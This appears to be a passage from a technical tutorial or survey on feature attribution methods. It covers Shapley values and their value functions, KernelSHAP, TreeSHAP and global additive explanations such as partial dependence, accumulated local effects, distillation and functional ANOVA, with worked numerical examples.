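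The proof uses the fact that every game is a sum of simple games, each of which has a fixed value if all the features in some set are present and zero otherwise. The running example is the sum of three simple games, with values of 2 for x1, 4 for x2 and 6 for both together. In each simple game, the dummy axiom assigns zero to features outside the set, while symmetry and efficiency require an equal split among the features inside it. By linearity, each feature's share of the full game is the sum of its shares of the simple games.

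Lundberg and Lee state the result with three properties: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is the same as completeness, and missingness requires that features absent from the input get zero attribution. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the feature's contribution rises or stays the same regardless of the other features. They claim that these properties make symmetry unnecessary.

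Sundararajan and Najmi disprove the claim with a counterexample, a method that always adds the features in one fixed order instead of averaging over all orders. It satisfies all three properties, but for x1·x2·x3 with every feature equal to 1 and a baseline of zero, it gives the whole output to x3 when x3 is added last. The uniqueness result therefore also requires symmetry.

A larger gap is that the axioms concern the game v, and a machine-learning model does not come with one. Someone has to decide what the model outputs when only some of its features are known. A slip in the same paper shows how much this choice can change the Shapley values. For min(x1, x2) at (5, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), Sundararajan and Najmi report values of 2.5 and −1.5. If absent features are set to zero, the output is 0 until both are present, so the values should be 0.5 and 0.5. Their numbers follow if an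 absent feature is instead left out of the minimum, so that x1 alone gives 5.

### Three meanings of an unknown feature

The *value function* is the rule that defines v(S). Sarpong and Commey call it often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. The three usual rules are:

- *Baseline*: unknown features take their values from one fixed reference input.
- *Marginal*: unknown features take their values from each example in the data in turn, and v(S) is the average output. Papers also call this rule interventional.
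- *Conditional*: v(S) is the average output over examples that agree with the input on the known features. Papers also call this rule observational.

The marginal rule ignores any correlation between known and unknown features. It keeps the correlation among the unknown features, because their values come from the same example.

Suppose that half the data are at (0, 0) and half at (1, 2), so that x1 and x2 always rise together. For the running example at (1, 2), the rules give these results:

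| Value function | Neither known | x1 known | x2 known | Both known | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 5 and 7 |
| Marginal | 6 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 2.5 and 3.5 |
| Conditional | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 3 and 3 |

Under the conditional rule, knowing either feature is enough to predict 12 because each determines the other, so the two get equal credit. When only x1 is known, the marginal rule averages f(1, 0) = 2 and f(1, 2) = 12, even though the input (1, 0) never occurs.

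The choice can also determine whether a feature receives any credit. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the example of the model f(x1, x2) = x1, which ignores x2. The two features are always equal, and each is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. At (1, 1), the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average. The marginal rule gives 0.5 to x1 and nothing to x2. The conditional rule gives 0.25 to each, because knowing either feature raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1.

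### The case for each value function

Janzing and colleagues regard the 0.25 for x2 as a mistake. They separate the true features of a person or object from the numbers that enter the program, and ask what would happen if someone set some of those numbers by hand. Setting x1 does not alter x2, so the other inputs should keep their usual distribution, which is the marginal rule. They need no assumptions about causes in the outside world, because a program's inputs cause its output. Lundberg and Lee had defined their values with the conditional rule and used the marginal rule as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal rule is the correct definition.

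Others consider the approximation a defect. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model, and extend the method to dependent features. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) objects that splicing examples together produces highly unrealistic inputs. In the example with data at (0, 0) and (1, 2), suppose the model returned 102 instead of 2 at (1, 0). Its predictions on the data would stay the same, but the marginal attributions at (1, 2) would change from 2.5 and 3.5 to 27.5 and −21.5.

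The conditional rule avoids such inputs but needs an estimate of how the unknown features depend on the known ones. Searching the data for matching examples fails when features are continuous. If no other example shares any of the input's values, knowing a single feature identifies the input, and every feature receives the same attribution regardless of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi showed this problem with a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of its ten features. The conditional rule attributed part of the prediction to the seven unused features, and a tiny amount of noise in the data made all ten attributions identical.

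They also claim that the conditional rule breaks linearity, but their example changes the players between games. When every game has the same features as players, the conditional average of a sum of models is the sum of their conditional averages, so each feature's attribution for the sum is the sum of its attributions for the individual models.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed baseline because people can choose it to suit the purpose of the explanation. For a rejected loan applicant, the baseline can have the same age as the applicant, so that age receives no credit and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. But someone must choose the baseline, and readers must keep it in mind. When no single baseline is compelling, they suggest averaging over baselines drawn from the data, which gives the marginal rule.

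In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right rule depends on the question, and they test two cases. Someone who wants to know how a particular model behaves should use the marginal rule, while someone who uses the model to learn about the world may prefer the conditional one.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and reset each applicant's highest-ranked features to their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost inevitable, because for a linear function the marginal attribution of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the reset lowers the log-odds.

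In the second, more informative test, Chen and colleagues used the measured activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, which tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional attributions found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal ones. When they fitted an Elastic Net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, the marginal attributions also spread credit across correlated genes. Biologists can therefore get some of the benefit of conditional attributions by choosing a different model.

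Attributing part of a prediction to a feature the model does not use can help in an audit. A lender may remove a protected characteristic from a model that still relies on close substitutes for it, and conditional attributions can reveal this reliance. But an auditor would be wrong to take such an attribution as proof that the model uses the characteristic as an input. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this as a dispute over indirect influence and finds serious problems with both rules, because the conditional rule requires an additional model of the data and the marginal rule evaluates the black box on inputs unlike its training data.

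Researchers still disagree about whether to use the conditional or the marginal rule. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional rule standard and estimates it with large models pretrained on tables. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of the widely used TreeSHAP software default to the marginal rule, and considers the question unsettled. A reader who sees only the term "SHAP values" cannot tell which rule was used for the unknown features.

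### KernelSHAP: the same values from a regression

Once the value function is fixed, Shapley values are also the coefficients of a weighted linear regression on masks. Lundberg and Lee call this version of LIME *KernelSHAP*. It minimises

Σ π(S) · (v(S) − φ0 − Σ φj)²

where the outer sum runs over all masks and the inner one over the features that mask S leaves on. The kernel is

π(S) = (p − 1) / [C(p, s) · s · (p − s)]

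where s is the number of features left on and C(p, s) is the number of masks of that size. The kernel is infinite for the empty and the full mask, which forces the regression to match both exactly. In practice, these two infinite weights become two constraints:

φ0 = v(no features)

φ1 + … + φp = v(all features) − v(no features)

For four features, the Shapley kernel gives a single mask a weight of 0.25 if one or three features are on and 0.125 if two are on. It gives nearly empty masks the same weight as nearly full ones, unlike LIME's kernel, which falls steadily with distance from the original input.

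To see why the kernel produces Shapley values, consider moving a little credit from feature j to feature i while the total stays fixed. At the minimum, such a move cannot reduce the error. It affects only masks that contain exactly one of the two features, and these come in pairs: a set T with i added and the same set with j added. The predicted effects of the features in T cancel within each pair, which leaves

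φi − φj = weighted average over T of [v(T and i) − v(T and j)]

with weights proportional to the kernel. Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the one for i gives the same expression with weights t!·(p − t − 2)! / (p − 1)!, where t is the size of T. These are the kernel weights multiplied by p/(p − 1). The regression and the Shapley formula therefore agree on every difference between two features and on the total, so they agree on every value.

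In the running example, the Shapley values for x1 and x2 differ by 2 − 4 = −2 and sum to 12, so they are 5 and 7. LIME with equal weights gave the same coefficients but an intercept of −1.5, and it was off by 1.5 on every mask. KernelSHAP's constraint sets the intercept to the true baseline output of 0, but this leaves an error of 3 when only one feature is present.

### An exact sum and its neighbours

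Shapley values satisfy completeness for any model. When features are added one at a time in a given order, each feature's contribution is the change in v when it is added, so the contributions sum to v with all features minus v with none. Averaging over orders preserves this total. An exact sum is therefore not evidence that the explanation describes the model well.

Shapley values don't show how the prediction changes at nearby inputs. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the attributions at (1, 2) depend on the model's outputs at only four points: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 2). Adding the term 10·x1·(1 − x1) to the function changes none of these outputs, so the attributions remain 5 and 7. But the slope for x1 at (1, 2) falls from 8 to −2, so a small increase in x1 now lowers the prediction.

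Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that Shapley values do not perform any local function approximation. This seems to contradict Han and colleagues, who included KernelSHAP among their eight local approximations. Both descriptions are accurate if the neighbourhood consists of mixtures of the input and the baseline, because all of those mixtures except the input itself can be far from the input.

### The cost of exact values and the shortcut for trees

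Computing exact Shapley values for p features requires evaluating v on all 2^p sets of features. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 sets, so if v is a marginal average over 100 examples, explaining one prediction takes about 105 million model outputs. KernelSHAP usually samples the sets instead. Lundberg and Lee found that estimating all the values jointly by regression needs fewer samples than estimating each one separately from the Shapley formula.

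For decision trees, exact values are much cheaper. *TreeSHAP* exploits the fact that a tree's output is a sum over its leaves, where each leaf contributes its prediction if the input reaches it and zero otherwise. With a fixed baseline, a mask leads to a given leaf only if it keeps certain features at their actual values and certain others at their baseline values. Suppose a leaf predicts c and needs r features of the first kind and q of the second. In a random order, the leaf becomes active if the r features all come before the q others. Counting those orders gives each feature's share:

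- each of the r features receives c·(r − 1)!·q! / (r + q)!
- each of the q features receives −c·r!·(q − 1)! / (r + q)!

For example, a tree might predict 300 rentals if the weather is both warm and dry and 100 otherwise. The tree splits first on temperature, then on rain. The input is warm and dry, and the baseline is cold and wet.

| Leaf | Prediction | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and dry | 300 | 150 | 150 |
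| Warm and wet | 100 | 50 | −50 |
| Cold | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 100 |

The attributions sum to the difference of 200, whereas gradient methods would give both features zero. The amount of computation grows with the number of leaves instead of the number of masks, and because Shapley values are linear, the method also works for ensembles. The marginal rule requires repeating the calculation for each example in the data. An older version, path-dependent TreeSHAP, instead fills in unknown features using the proportions of training examples that went down each branch. This is a different value function and can give different attributions.

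Neural networks have no comparable exact shortcut. Deep SHAP applies Shapley values layer by layer, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that its results depend on how the network arranges the calculation. For x1·x2·x3 with every feature equal to 1 and a zero baseline, the correct Shapley value of each feature is 1/3. Deep SHAP instead gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies x1 and x2 first, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies x2 and x3 first.

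### Estimating values for other models

Recent estimators use trees to explain models that are not trees. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes one, RegressionMSR, which samples masks, queries the black box on them, and fits a tree ensemble to predict the outputs from the masks. It calculates the ensemble's Shapley values exactly, then estimates the Shapley values of the ensemble's prediction errors and adds them as a correction.

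The correction uses *maximum sample reuse* (MSR), in which every sampled mask contributes to the estimate for every feature. MSR alone is noisy because its variance grows with the square of the outputs. If the trees' errors are a tenth as large as the original outputs, the variance falls by a factor of about 100.

Thies and colleagues extend the approach to interactions with ProxySHAP. On 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, they report lower errors than the previous best methods, which were ProxySPEX for small numbers of model calls and KernelSHAP-IQ for large ones. The mean squared error was often orders of magnitude smaller. In one example, explaining how an image-and-text model matched a picture to a caption took 2,048 model calls.

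On 32 tabular datasets, the correction reliably improved the Shapley values of single features but could worsen estimates of interactions. For interactions among k of p features, the bound on the correction's variance grows with p to the power k − 1. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. These errors are distances from the exact values for a chosen value function, so a better estimator does not help to decide between a split of 2.5 and 3.5 and a split of 3 and 3.

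### When Shapley values recover an additive model

Bordt and von Luxburg showed that Shapley values recover a generalized additive model. The result holds for the marginal rule however strongly the features are correlated, and for the conditional rule if the features are independent. They checked it by training an additive model on American census data and estimating the model's Shapley values with the standard KernelSHAP software. For the feature they plotted, the estimates lay almost exactly on the model's stepped curve.

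The conditional rule requires independent features, as the model f(x1, x2) = x1 shows. Its expected outputs at (1, 1) were 0.5 with neither feature known and 1 with either or both known. The four-output calculation of an interaction therefore gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, although the model has no interaction. This value comes from the correlation in the data, and the Shapley values divide it equally between the two features. Fumagalli and colleagues derive the same effect for any linear function of two correlated, normally distributed features whose coefficients are not both zero.

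If the model has interactions, its Shapley values cannot reveal them. The linear function 5·x1 + 3.5·x2 has no interactions, but its Shapley values at (1, 2) are also 5 and 7. A feature's main effect can also cancel its share of an interaction. At (1, −4/3), x1 has a main effect of 2 and half of an interaction of −4, so its Shapley value is 0, even though setting x1 to zero would raise the output by 2.

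To separate these effects, Bordt and von Luxburg define *n-Shapley values*, which assign a number to every group of up to n features. With n = 1 they are the ordinary Shapley values. With n = 2, a pair's value is its average interaction over the possible sets of other known features, and a single feature's value is its Shapley value minus half the value of each pair it belongs to. In the running example, the values are 6 for the pair, 5 − 3 = 2 for x1 and 7 − 3 = 4 for x2, which are the three terms of the function.

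n-Shapley values recover any model whose interactions involve at most n features, under the same conditions on the value function. If n is too small, the lower-order terms can be misleading. For a product of three features that equals 8 when all are on and 0 otherwise, the ordinary Shapley values are 8/3 each. With n = 2, every pair receives 4 and every feature receives −4/3, although no feature has any effect on its own. Only n = 3 correctly assigns 8 to the triple and 0 to everything else.

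High-order interactions are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested checkerboard functions, which consist of a single interaction, with up to a million samples for each value of v. They could measure a three-way interaction precisely but could only detect a seven-way one. With too few samples, false effects appeared at lower orders.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) uses the correspondence in the other direction. It fits an additive model with interaction terms and computes Shapley values from it in constant time, without sampling masks for each prediction. For the running example with a zero baseline, the model would have the terms 2·x1, x2² and 3·x1·x2, and the Shapley value of x1 at any input would be 2·x1 + 1.5·x1·x2.

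## Building one additive explanation for the whole model

The Shapley value 2·x1 + 1.5·x1·x2 changes with x2, so a single curve for x1 can't represent it. A global additive explanation needs one curve per feature, which researchers can obtain in several ways.

All of these methods average or fit over a set of inputs, so the curves depend on which inputs are used. For the running example, suppose x1 and x2 are independent and uniform on [−2, 2]. Then x1 and x2 average 0, while x2² and the output of f both average 4/3.

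### Averaging the model's outputs

Jerome Friedman introduced *partial dependence* in 2001. To compute it, one sets a feature to the same value in every example, leaves the other features alone, and averages the predictions. In the bicycle data, the point of the curve at 20 °C is the network's average forecast over all 17,000 or so hours, with the temperature changed to 20 °C in each of them. For a value z of feature i,

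qi(z) = average over all examples of f(example with xi changed to z)

Each of these curves contains the model's average prediction, so the sum of p curves would contain it p times. Tan and colleagues therefore centre every curve by subtracting its own average, and add the average prediction h0 once:

PD(x) = h0 + Σ [qi(xi) − average of qi]

Their formula averages qi over the distinct values of the feature, while Asashiba and colleagues average it over the feature's distribution in the data. The difference matters when some values are rare. Suppose a feature is 0 in 90% of the examples and 1 in the rest, and its partial dependence is 0 at the first value and 10 at the second. The average is 5 over the two values but 1 over the data. Subtracting 5 instead of 1 would make the explanation's average prediction 4 too low.

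In the running example, setting x1 to z and averaging over x2 gives 2·z + 4/3, and setting x2 to z and averaging over x1 gives z². The centred curves are 2·x1 and x2² − 4/3, and the explanation is

4/3 + 2·x1 + (x2² − 4/3) = 2·x1 + x2²

At (1, 2) the additive explanation gives 6, but the model gives 12. The term 3·x1·x2 adds nothing to either curve because it averages to zero at every fixed value of x1 or x2.

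Partial dependence can require predictions for inputs that never occur, such as a January night at 35 °C. A *marginal plot* avoids this by averaging only over examples that actually have the value in question:

ri(z) = average of f over the examples with xi = z

The name is confusing because the average uses the conditional distribution of the other features, not their marginal one. When few examples share an exact value, the average can include examples in a small range around it. The centring step is the same as for partial dependence, and the two methods give the same curves if the features are independent.

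If the features are correlated, a marginal plot mixes their effects. Suppose x2 always equals x1 and the model is the additive function 2·x1 + x2². Before centring, the marginal plot for x1 is then 2·x1 + x1², which includes the effect of x2. Partial dependence gives the correct 2·x1, plus a constant.

### Accumulating local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed *accumulated local effects* (ALE) to avoid both problems. The method averages differences between predictions instead of the predictions themselves:

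1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that contain about equal numbers of examples.
2. For each example in an interval, move the feature to the upper edge and then to the lower edge, keep the other features as they are, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages, from the lowest interval to the one that contains the value of interest.
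5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

For a smooth model and very narrow intervals, this amounts to averaging the slope at each value of the feature and integrating the result. In the running example, the slope for x1 is 2 + 3·x2, which averages 2, so the centred curve is 2·x1. The slope for x2 is 2·x2 + 3·x1, which averages 2·x2 at each value of x2 and integrates to x2², or x2² − 4/3 after centring.

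For the earlier function 2·x1 + x2², with x2 always equal to x1, the two predictions for each example use the same x2, so x2² cancels in the subtraction and the curve for x1 is 2·x1. Each example also stays within its own interval, so the altered inputs remain close to real ones. Apley trained 50 neural networks on data with two nearly equal features. The ALE curves were close to the true effects every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

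ALE needs no derivatives, so it also works for trees. For the tree that predicts 300 rentals above 15 °C and 100 below, the interval containing 15 °C contributes a difference of 200 and the others contribute 0. The ALE curve is therefore flat except for a rise of 200 at the threshold, whereas gradient × input gave temperature no effect.

### Averaging local attributions

Another approach is to explain every example separately and then combine the results. If we plot each hour's Shapley value for temperature against the temperature, we get a cloud of points instead of a curve. Tan and colleagues average the points at each temperature and call the resulting explanation *gSHAP*:

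gSHAP(x) = h0 + Σ (average of φi over the examples that share the value xi)

With the marginal value function, the Shapley value of x1 in the running example is 2·x1 + 1.5·x1·x2, and that of x2 is x2² − 4/3 + 1.5·x1·x2. Averaging each value over the other feature removes the product term and leaves 2·x1 and x2² − 4/3, the same curves as before.

*gGRAD* does the same with gradient × input:

gGRAD(x) = f(0) + Σ (average of slope × xi over the examples that share the value xi)

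These formulas follow Tan and colleagues' text rather than their printed formulas, which average over all the examples at once. In the earlier version of the paper, they state that both methods average at each unique feature value. The printed gSHAP formula cannot be what they intended. Shapley values sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, so their total averages zero over the data, and the printed formula would return the average prediction for every input.

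gGRAD does not reproduce the curves of the other methods. For x2, gradient × input is 2·x2² + 3·x1·x2, which averages 2·x2² at each value of x2. The explanation is therefore 2·x1 + 2·x2², which doubles the effect of the squared term. At (1, 2) it gives 10, closer to the true 12 than the 6 from partial dependence, but this is luck. Over the whole range of inputs, its mean squared error is 19.2, compared with 16 for partial dependence. It would make the same mistake on 2·x1 + x2², which has no interaction for it to miss.

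A few extreme slopes can also distort gGRAD. Tan and colleagues found this with a small network trained on the Magic classification dataset. About 99% of the network's slopes were between −5.6 and 6, but 16 had magnitudes above 1,000, and these produced extreme predictions for several examples.

gSHAP has a milder problem. Partial dependence uses every example at every point of the curve, but gSHAP uses only those that share a value, so its curves are more jagged. Asashiba and colleagues advise smoothing the cloud of Shapley values for this reason.

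### Training an additive student

Distillation treats the black-box model as a *teacher* and trains an additive *student* to imitate it. It starts from a set of inputs, which need no labels, and records the teacher's output F for each. It then chooses the constant and all the curves together to minimise the average squared difference between teacher and student:

(1/n) · Σ (F(x) − h0 − h1(x1) − … − hp(xp))²

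The sum runs over the n inputs. For a classifier, F is the log-odds.

The formula doesn't specify what kind of curve the student uses, and Tan and colleagues tried two. In *Student Additive Splines* (SAS), every curve is a cubic spline, a chain of cubic polynomials that join smoothly. Training penalises wiggly curves and sets the strength of the penalty by cross-validation.

In *Student Bagged Additive Boosted Trees* (SAT), each feature's curve is the sum of many small decision trees that split only on that feature, so it looks like a staircase. Training cycles through the features. For each one, it subtracts the student's current prediction from the teacher's output, fits a small tree to the difference using only that feature, and adds the tree to the feature's curve. Because trees are sensitive to which examples they learn from, the procedure also trains on several random resamples of the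 data and averages the results, which is known as *bagging*.

In the running example, the trees for x1 add up to a step function close to 2·x1, and those for x2 add up to one close to x2² − 4/3. The student's errors still contain the full 3·x1·x2 term, but they average zero at each value of either feature, so adding another one-feature tree would not reduce them.

Tan and colleagues found that the two kinds of student gave similar curves. Trees follow sudden jumps better, but their curves are somewhat more jagged where there are few examples. Either kind can also include effects of pairs of features, but the result is then no longer one curve per feature.

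The methods need different kinds of access to the model. The last column of the table assumes 17,000 examples, as in the bicycle data, and curves with 50 points.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Amount of computation |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | Outputs for altered inputs | 850,000 outputs per curve |
| Marginal plot | Outputs for the existing data | 17,000 outputs for all curves |
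| ALE | Outputs for slightly altered inputs | 34,000 outputs per curve |
| gSHAP | Outputs for many mixtures of inputs | 17,000 Shapley calculations for all curves |
| gGRAD | Slopes | 17,000 forward and backward passes for all curves |
| Distillation | Outputs for the existing data | 17,000 outputs for all curves, plus training the student |

According to Apley, partial dependence needs a prediction for every example at every point of the curve, while ALE needs two per example regardless of the number of intervals. Distillation can use a record of the model's past inputs and outputs, so it works even for someone who cannot query the model again.

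### Splitting a function with functional ANOVA

*Functional ANOVA* (short for analysis of variance), which splits a function into main effects and interactions, shows what these curves keep and what they leave out. *PDD-SHAP* (2022) writes it as a recursion, in which each effect is an average minus all the simpler effects it contains:

f0 = average of f

fi(xi) = average of f with xi fixed − f0

fij(xi, xj) = average of f with xi and xj fixed − fi(xi) − fj(xj) − f0

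The main effects are therefore the centred partial dependence curves. If the features are independent, the split is the only one in which every effect averages to zero over each of its own features, a requirement that *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) calls the vanishing condition. The effects are then uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the model's output.

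| Part of the running example | Effect | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 alone | 2·x1 | 5.33 | 23% |
| x2 alone | x2² − 4/3 | 1.42 | 6% |
| x1 and x2 together | 3·x1·x2 | 16.00 | 70% |
| Whole function | | 22.76 | 100% |

The additive part, 4/3 + 2·x1 + (x2² − 4/3), carries only about 30% of the variance.

Without the vanishing condition, effects can move between the terms without changing any prediction. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* with two features that are each 0 or 1. The function "x1 and x2", which is 1 only when both features are 1, can be written as a pure interaction, x1·x2. With the condition, and with all four inputs equally common, the same function has an average of 0.25, a main effect for each feature of +0.25 at 1 and −0.25 at 0, and an interaction of size 0.25 that accounts for only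 a third of the variance. The function "x1 or x2" has the same main effects, a higher average, and the same interaction with its sign reversed.

Lengerich and colleagues also give an algorithm that computes the split exactly for tree-based models, whose effects are tables of constants. It subtracts the average of each row and column of an interaction table and adds those averages to the main effects. In the running example, with inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 2), the table of 3·x1·x2 has the rows (0, 0) for x1 = 0 and (0, 6) for x1 = 1. The row averages are 0 and 3, and subtracting them leaves (0, 0) and (−3, 3). The column averages are then −1.5 and 1.5, and subtracting them leaves (1.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5). Every row and column now averages zero, so the algorithm stops. It may need more passes when some inputs are more common than others, but the amount left to move shrinks quickly.

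The main effect of x1 now rises by 5 between 0 and 1, and the main effect of x2 rises by 7 between 0 and 2. These rises equal the coefficients that LIME gave with equal weights. The additive part equals 10.5 at (1, 2) and accounts for 89% of the variance, whereas with uniform inputs it equals 6 and accounts for 30%. How additive a model is therefore depends on the distribution of its inputs as well as its formula.

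A rule from Fumagalli and colleagues explains the change. When the features are independent, a product term in x1 and x2 adds its coefficient times the average of x2 to the slope of x1's main effect. That average is 0 on [−2, 2], so the slope stays at 2. It is 1 on the four inputs, so the slope is 2 + 3·1 = 5.

### Why partial dependence and distillation agree

If the features are independent, partial dependence gives the same explanation as an ideal student, one with unlimited data and no restrictions on its curves. To prove this, let A be the average prediction plus the centred partial dependence curves, and let R = f − A be the remainder.

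If we fix one feature xi and average over the others, the average of f is f0 + fi(xi) by the definition of partial dependence. A has the same average, because each of the other curves averages zero. So R = f − A averages zero when we fix any one feature at any value, which makes it uncorrelated with any function of one feature and with any sum of such functions.

Now let G be any additive student. A − G is additive too, so it is uncorrelated with R, and the squared error splits into two parts:

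average of (f − G)² = average of (A − G)² + average of R²

The last term does not depend on the student. Setting G = A makes the other term zero, so A is the best additive explanation. In the running example, R is 3·x1·x2 and the average of R² is 16, so no additive student can have a root mean squared error below 4.

The proof requires independent features because otherwise fixing one feature could change the averages of the other curves. Even with independent features, the methods' results can differ somewhat in practice. *Interaction Decomposition of prediction function* (2024) points out that this is because they estimate effects from data in different ways.

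*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) states the same result as a proposition. It concludes that a practitioner who explains a black box with one-feature curves loses exactly as much accuracy as one who fits an additive model directly to the data. This holds if the black box has learned the true relationship. Otherwise the two additive models approximate different functions, and one can be much more accurate than the other.

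### Checking that the curves describe the model

The experiment with artificial data that introduced the difference between fidelity and accuracy is a case of this kind. Tan and colleagues generated the labels from the formula

F1(x) = 3·x1 + x2³ − π^x3 + exp(−2·x4²) + 1/(2 + |x5|) + x6·log|x6| + √(2·|x7|) + max(0, x7) + x8⁴ + 2·cos(π·x8)

All features were independent and uniform on [−1, 1], including two extra features that had no effect. Two networks were trained and explained, one with two layers of 512 units and a smaller one with a single layer of 8. The table gives the root mean squared errors against the labels.

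| Network | Network's own error | Distilled explanation (SAT) | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 512 units | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| One layer of 8 units | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Each explanation is about as inaccurate as its network. If the explanations described the data instead, both would have errors near 0.02, the error of the additive model trained on the labels. Partial dependence and distillation also have the same errors as each other, as the proof suggests they would for independent features.

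In the earlier version, Tan and colleagues used the curves to predict where the networks' errors would be larger or smaller. They sampled inputs at which the large network's curves departed from the true formula, and its error there was 0.17, compared with 0.14 overall. For the small network, they sampled inputs at which the curves matched the formula, and its error was 0.42, compared with 0.48 overall in that version. Both differences are small but in the expected direction. F1 also has no interactions, so the test cannot show how well the curves describe a network that has learned interactions.

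Another test used medical records of pneumonia patients. Tan and colleagues trained one network on measurements such as blood oxygen and breathing rate after grouping them into ranges that medical experts had chosen. They trained the student to predict the network's outputs from the ungrouped measurements. Its curves still showed the ranges, which it could have learned only from the network.

### Maximum interpretation decomposition

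Iwasawa and Matsumori introduced *maximum interpretation decomposition* (MID) in 2025, a version of distillation that uses the centring from functional ANOVA. It finds the sum of effects that leaves the smallest share of the model's variance unexplained. The user chooses whether to allow only main effects or pairwise interactions as well. An interaction must average zero at every value of either feature, so that it cannot include part of a main effect. The midr software by Asashiba and colleagues implements MID.

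midr represents each value of a feature as a set of weights on a grid of points. All the effects then come from one least-squares problem, without the rounds of boosting that SAT needs. Like other forms of distillation, it uses only the model's outputs on the data, so two models that agree on every input that can occur receive the same explanation, whatever they would predict elsewhere. In a simulation with two nearly equal features, its curves were close to those of ALE and to the true effects, while partial dependence was unreliable.

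Sometimes several decompositions fit equally well. If x1 and x2 are always equal, a model that returns x1 has the same outputs as one that returns x2 or the average of the two. midr then chooses the decomposition with the smallest squared effects, which here splits the effect equally between the two features, as conditional Shapley values did. This makes the answer unique but no more correct than the alternatives. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) attributes such ties to gaps in the data rather than the method, and notes that they arise in any similar decomposition when many combinations of categories never occur.

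Asashiba and colleagues demonstrate midr on a small neural network trained on 2,000 examples from

y = 10·sin(π·x1·x2) + 20·(x3 − 0.5)² + 10·x4 + 5·x5 + noise

The data also had five irrelevant features, and all ten features were independent and uniform between 0 and 1. With 10 main effects and 45 interactions, the surrogate left 0.12% of the variance in the network's outputs unexplained on the training data and 0.53% on new data. They warn that a surrogate can overfit the model's outputs on the training data, and the gap between those two figures is a mild example.

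The formula is an easy case for an additive explanation. Although it contains a product inside a sine, its main effects, which curves alone can represent, account for about 92.5% of the variance of the noise-free function.

Including all pairs of features makes the computation much larger. For 10,000 examples with 16 features, midr had to estimate 3,400 numbers, which took 18 seconds with the fastest solver tested and half an hour with the slowest. With the same grid and only main effects, it would have to estimate 400.

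## What is lost when the model is not additive

An explanation without interactions takes less computation, but it must either omit the model's interactions or add part of them to the single-feature curves. How much is added to each curve depends on the method and the data, so the same model can have quite different curves.

### Why the curves are not unique

The running example, f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x2² + 3·x1·x2, has no unique additive explanation because of its interaction.

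Tan and colleagues point out that correlated features cause a similar problem even when the model is additive. Suppose the model is 2·x1 + x2², and x2 equals x1 in all the data. Three different pairs of curves then give the correct output for every input that occurs.

| Curve for x1 | Curve for x2 | Output at (2, 2) | Output at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2·x1 | x2² | 8 | 6 |
| 2·x1 + x1² | 0 | 8 | 3 |
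| 0 | 2·x2 + x2² | 8 | 8 |

Someone who can query the model at (1, 2) will get 6 and can rule out the last two explanations, which is impossible with only a record of past outputs.

Real features are rarely identical, but a high correlation is enough to make their curves uncertain. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.988. Adding x1 to the first feature's curve and subtracting x2 from the second's changes both slopes by 1, but it changes the explanation's output by only x1 − x2, which has a standard deviation of 0.15.

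### How curves absorb an interaction

Tan and colleagues tested what happens to interactions by adding three of them to F1, the formula they had used to check whether the curves describe the network:

F2(x) = F1(x) + x1·x2 + |x3|^(2·|x4|) + sec(x3·x5·x6)

Here sec is 1 divided by the cosine. The features were again independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. They trained a network with two layers of 512 units on 50,000 examples and explained it with partial dependence, gSHAP and distillation.

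The only term in F2 that involves x4 alone is exp(−2·x4²), which they call its main effect. Its *total effect* also includes the average contribution of the interaction at each value of x4. Averaging |x3|^(2·|x4|) over x3 gives 1/(2·|x4| + 1), so

total effect of x4 = exp(−2·x4²) + 1/(2·|x4| + 1)

Between x4 = 0 and x4 = 1, the main effect falls by 0.86 and the total effect by 1.53. The total effect also has a sharp point at 0, where the main effect is smooth.

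For x3, x4 and x5, the curves from all three methods looked much more like the total effects than the main effects, and gSHAP came closest. For x1 and x2, the curves looked the same as the main effects, because x1·x2 averages to zero when either feature is held fixed.

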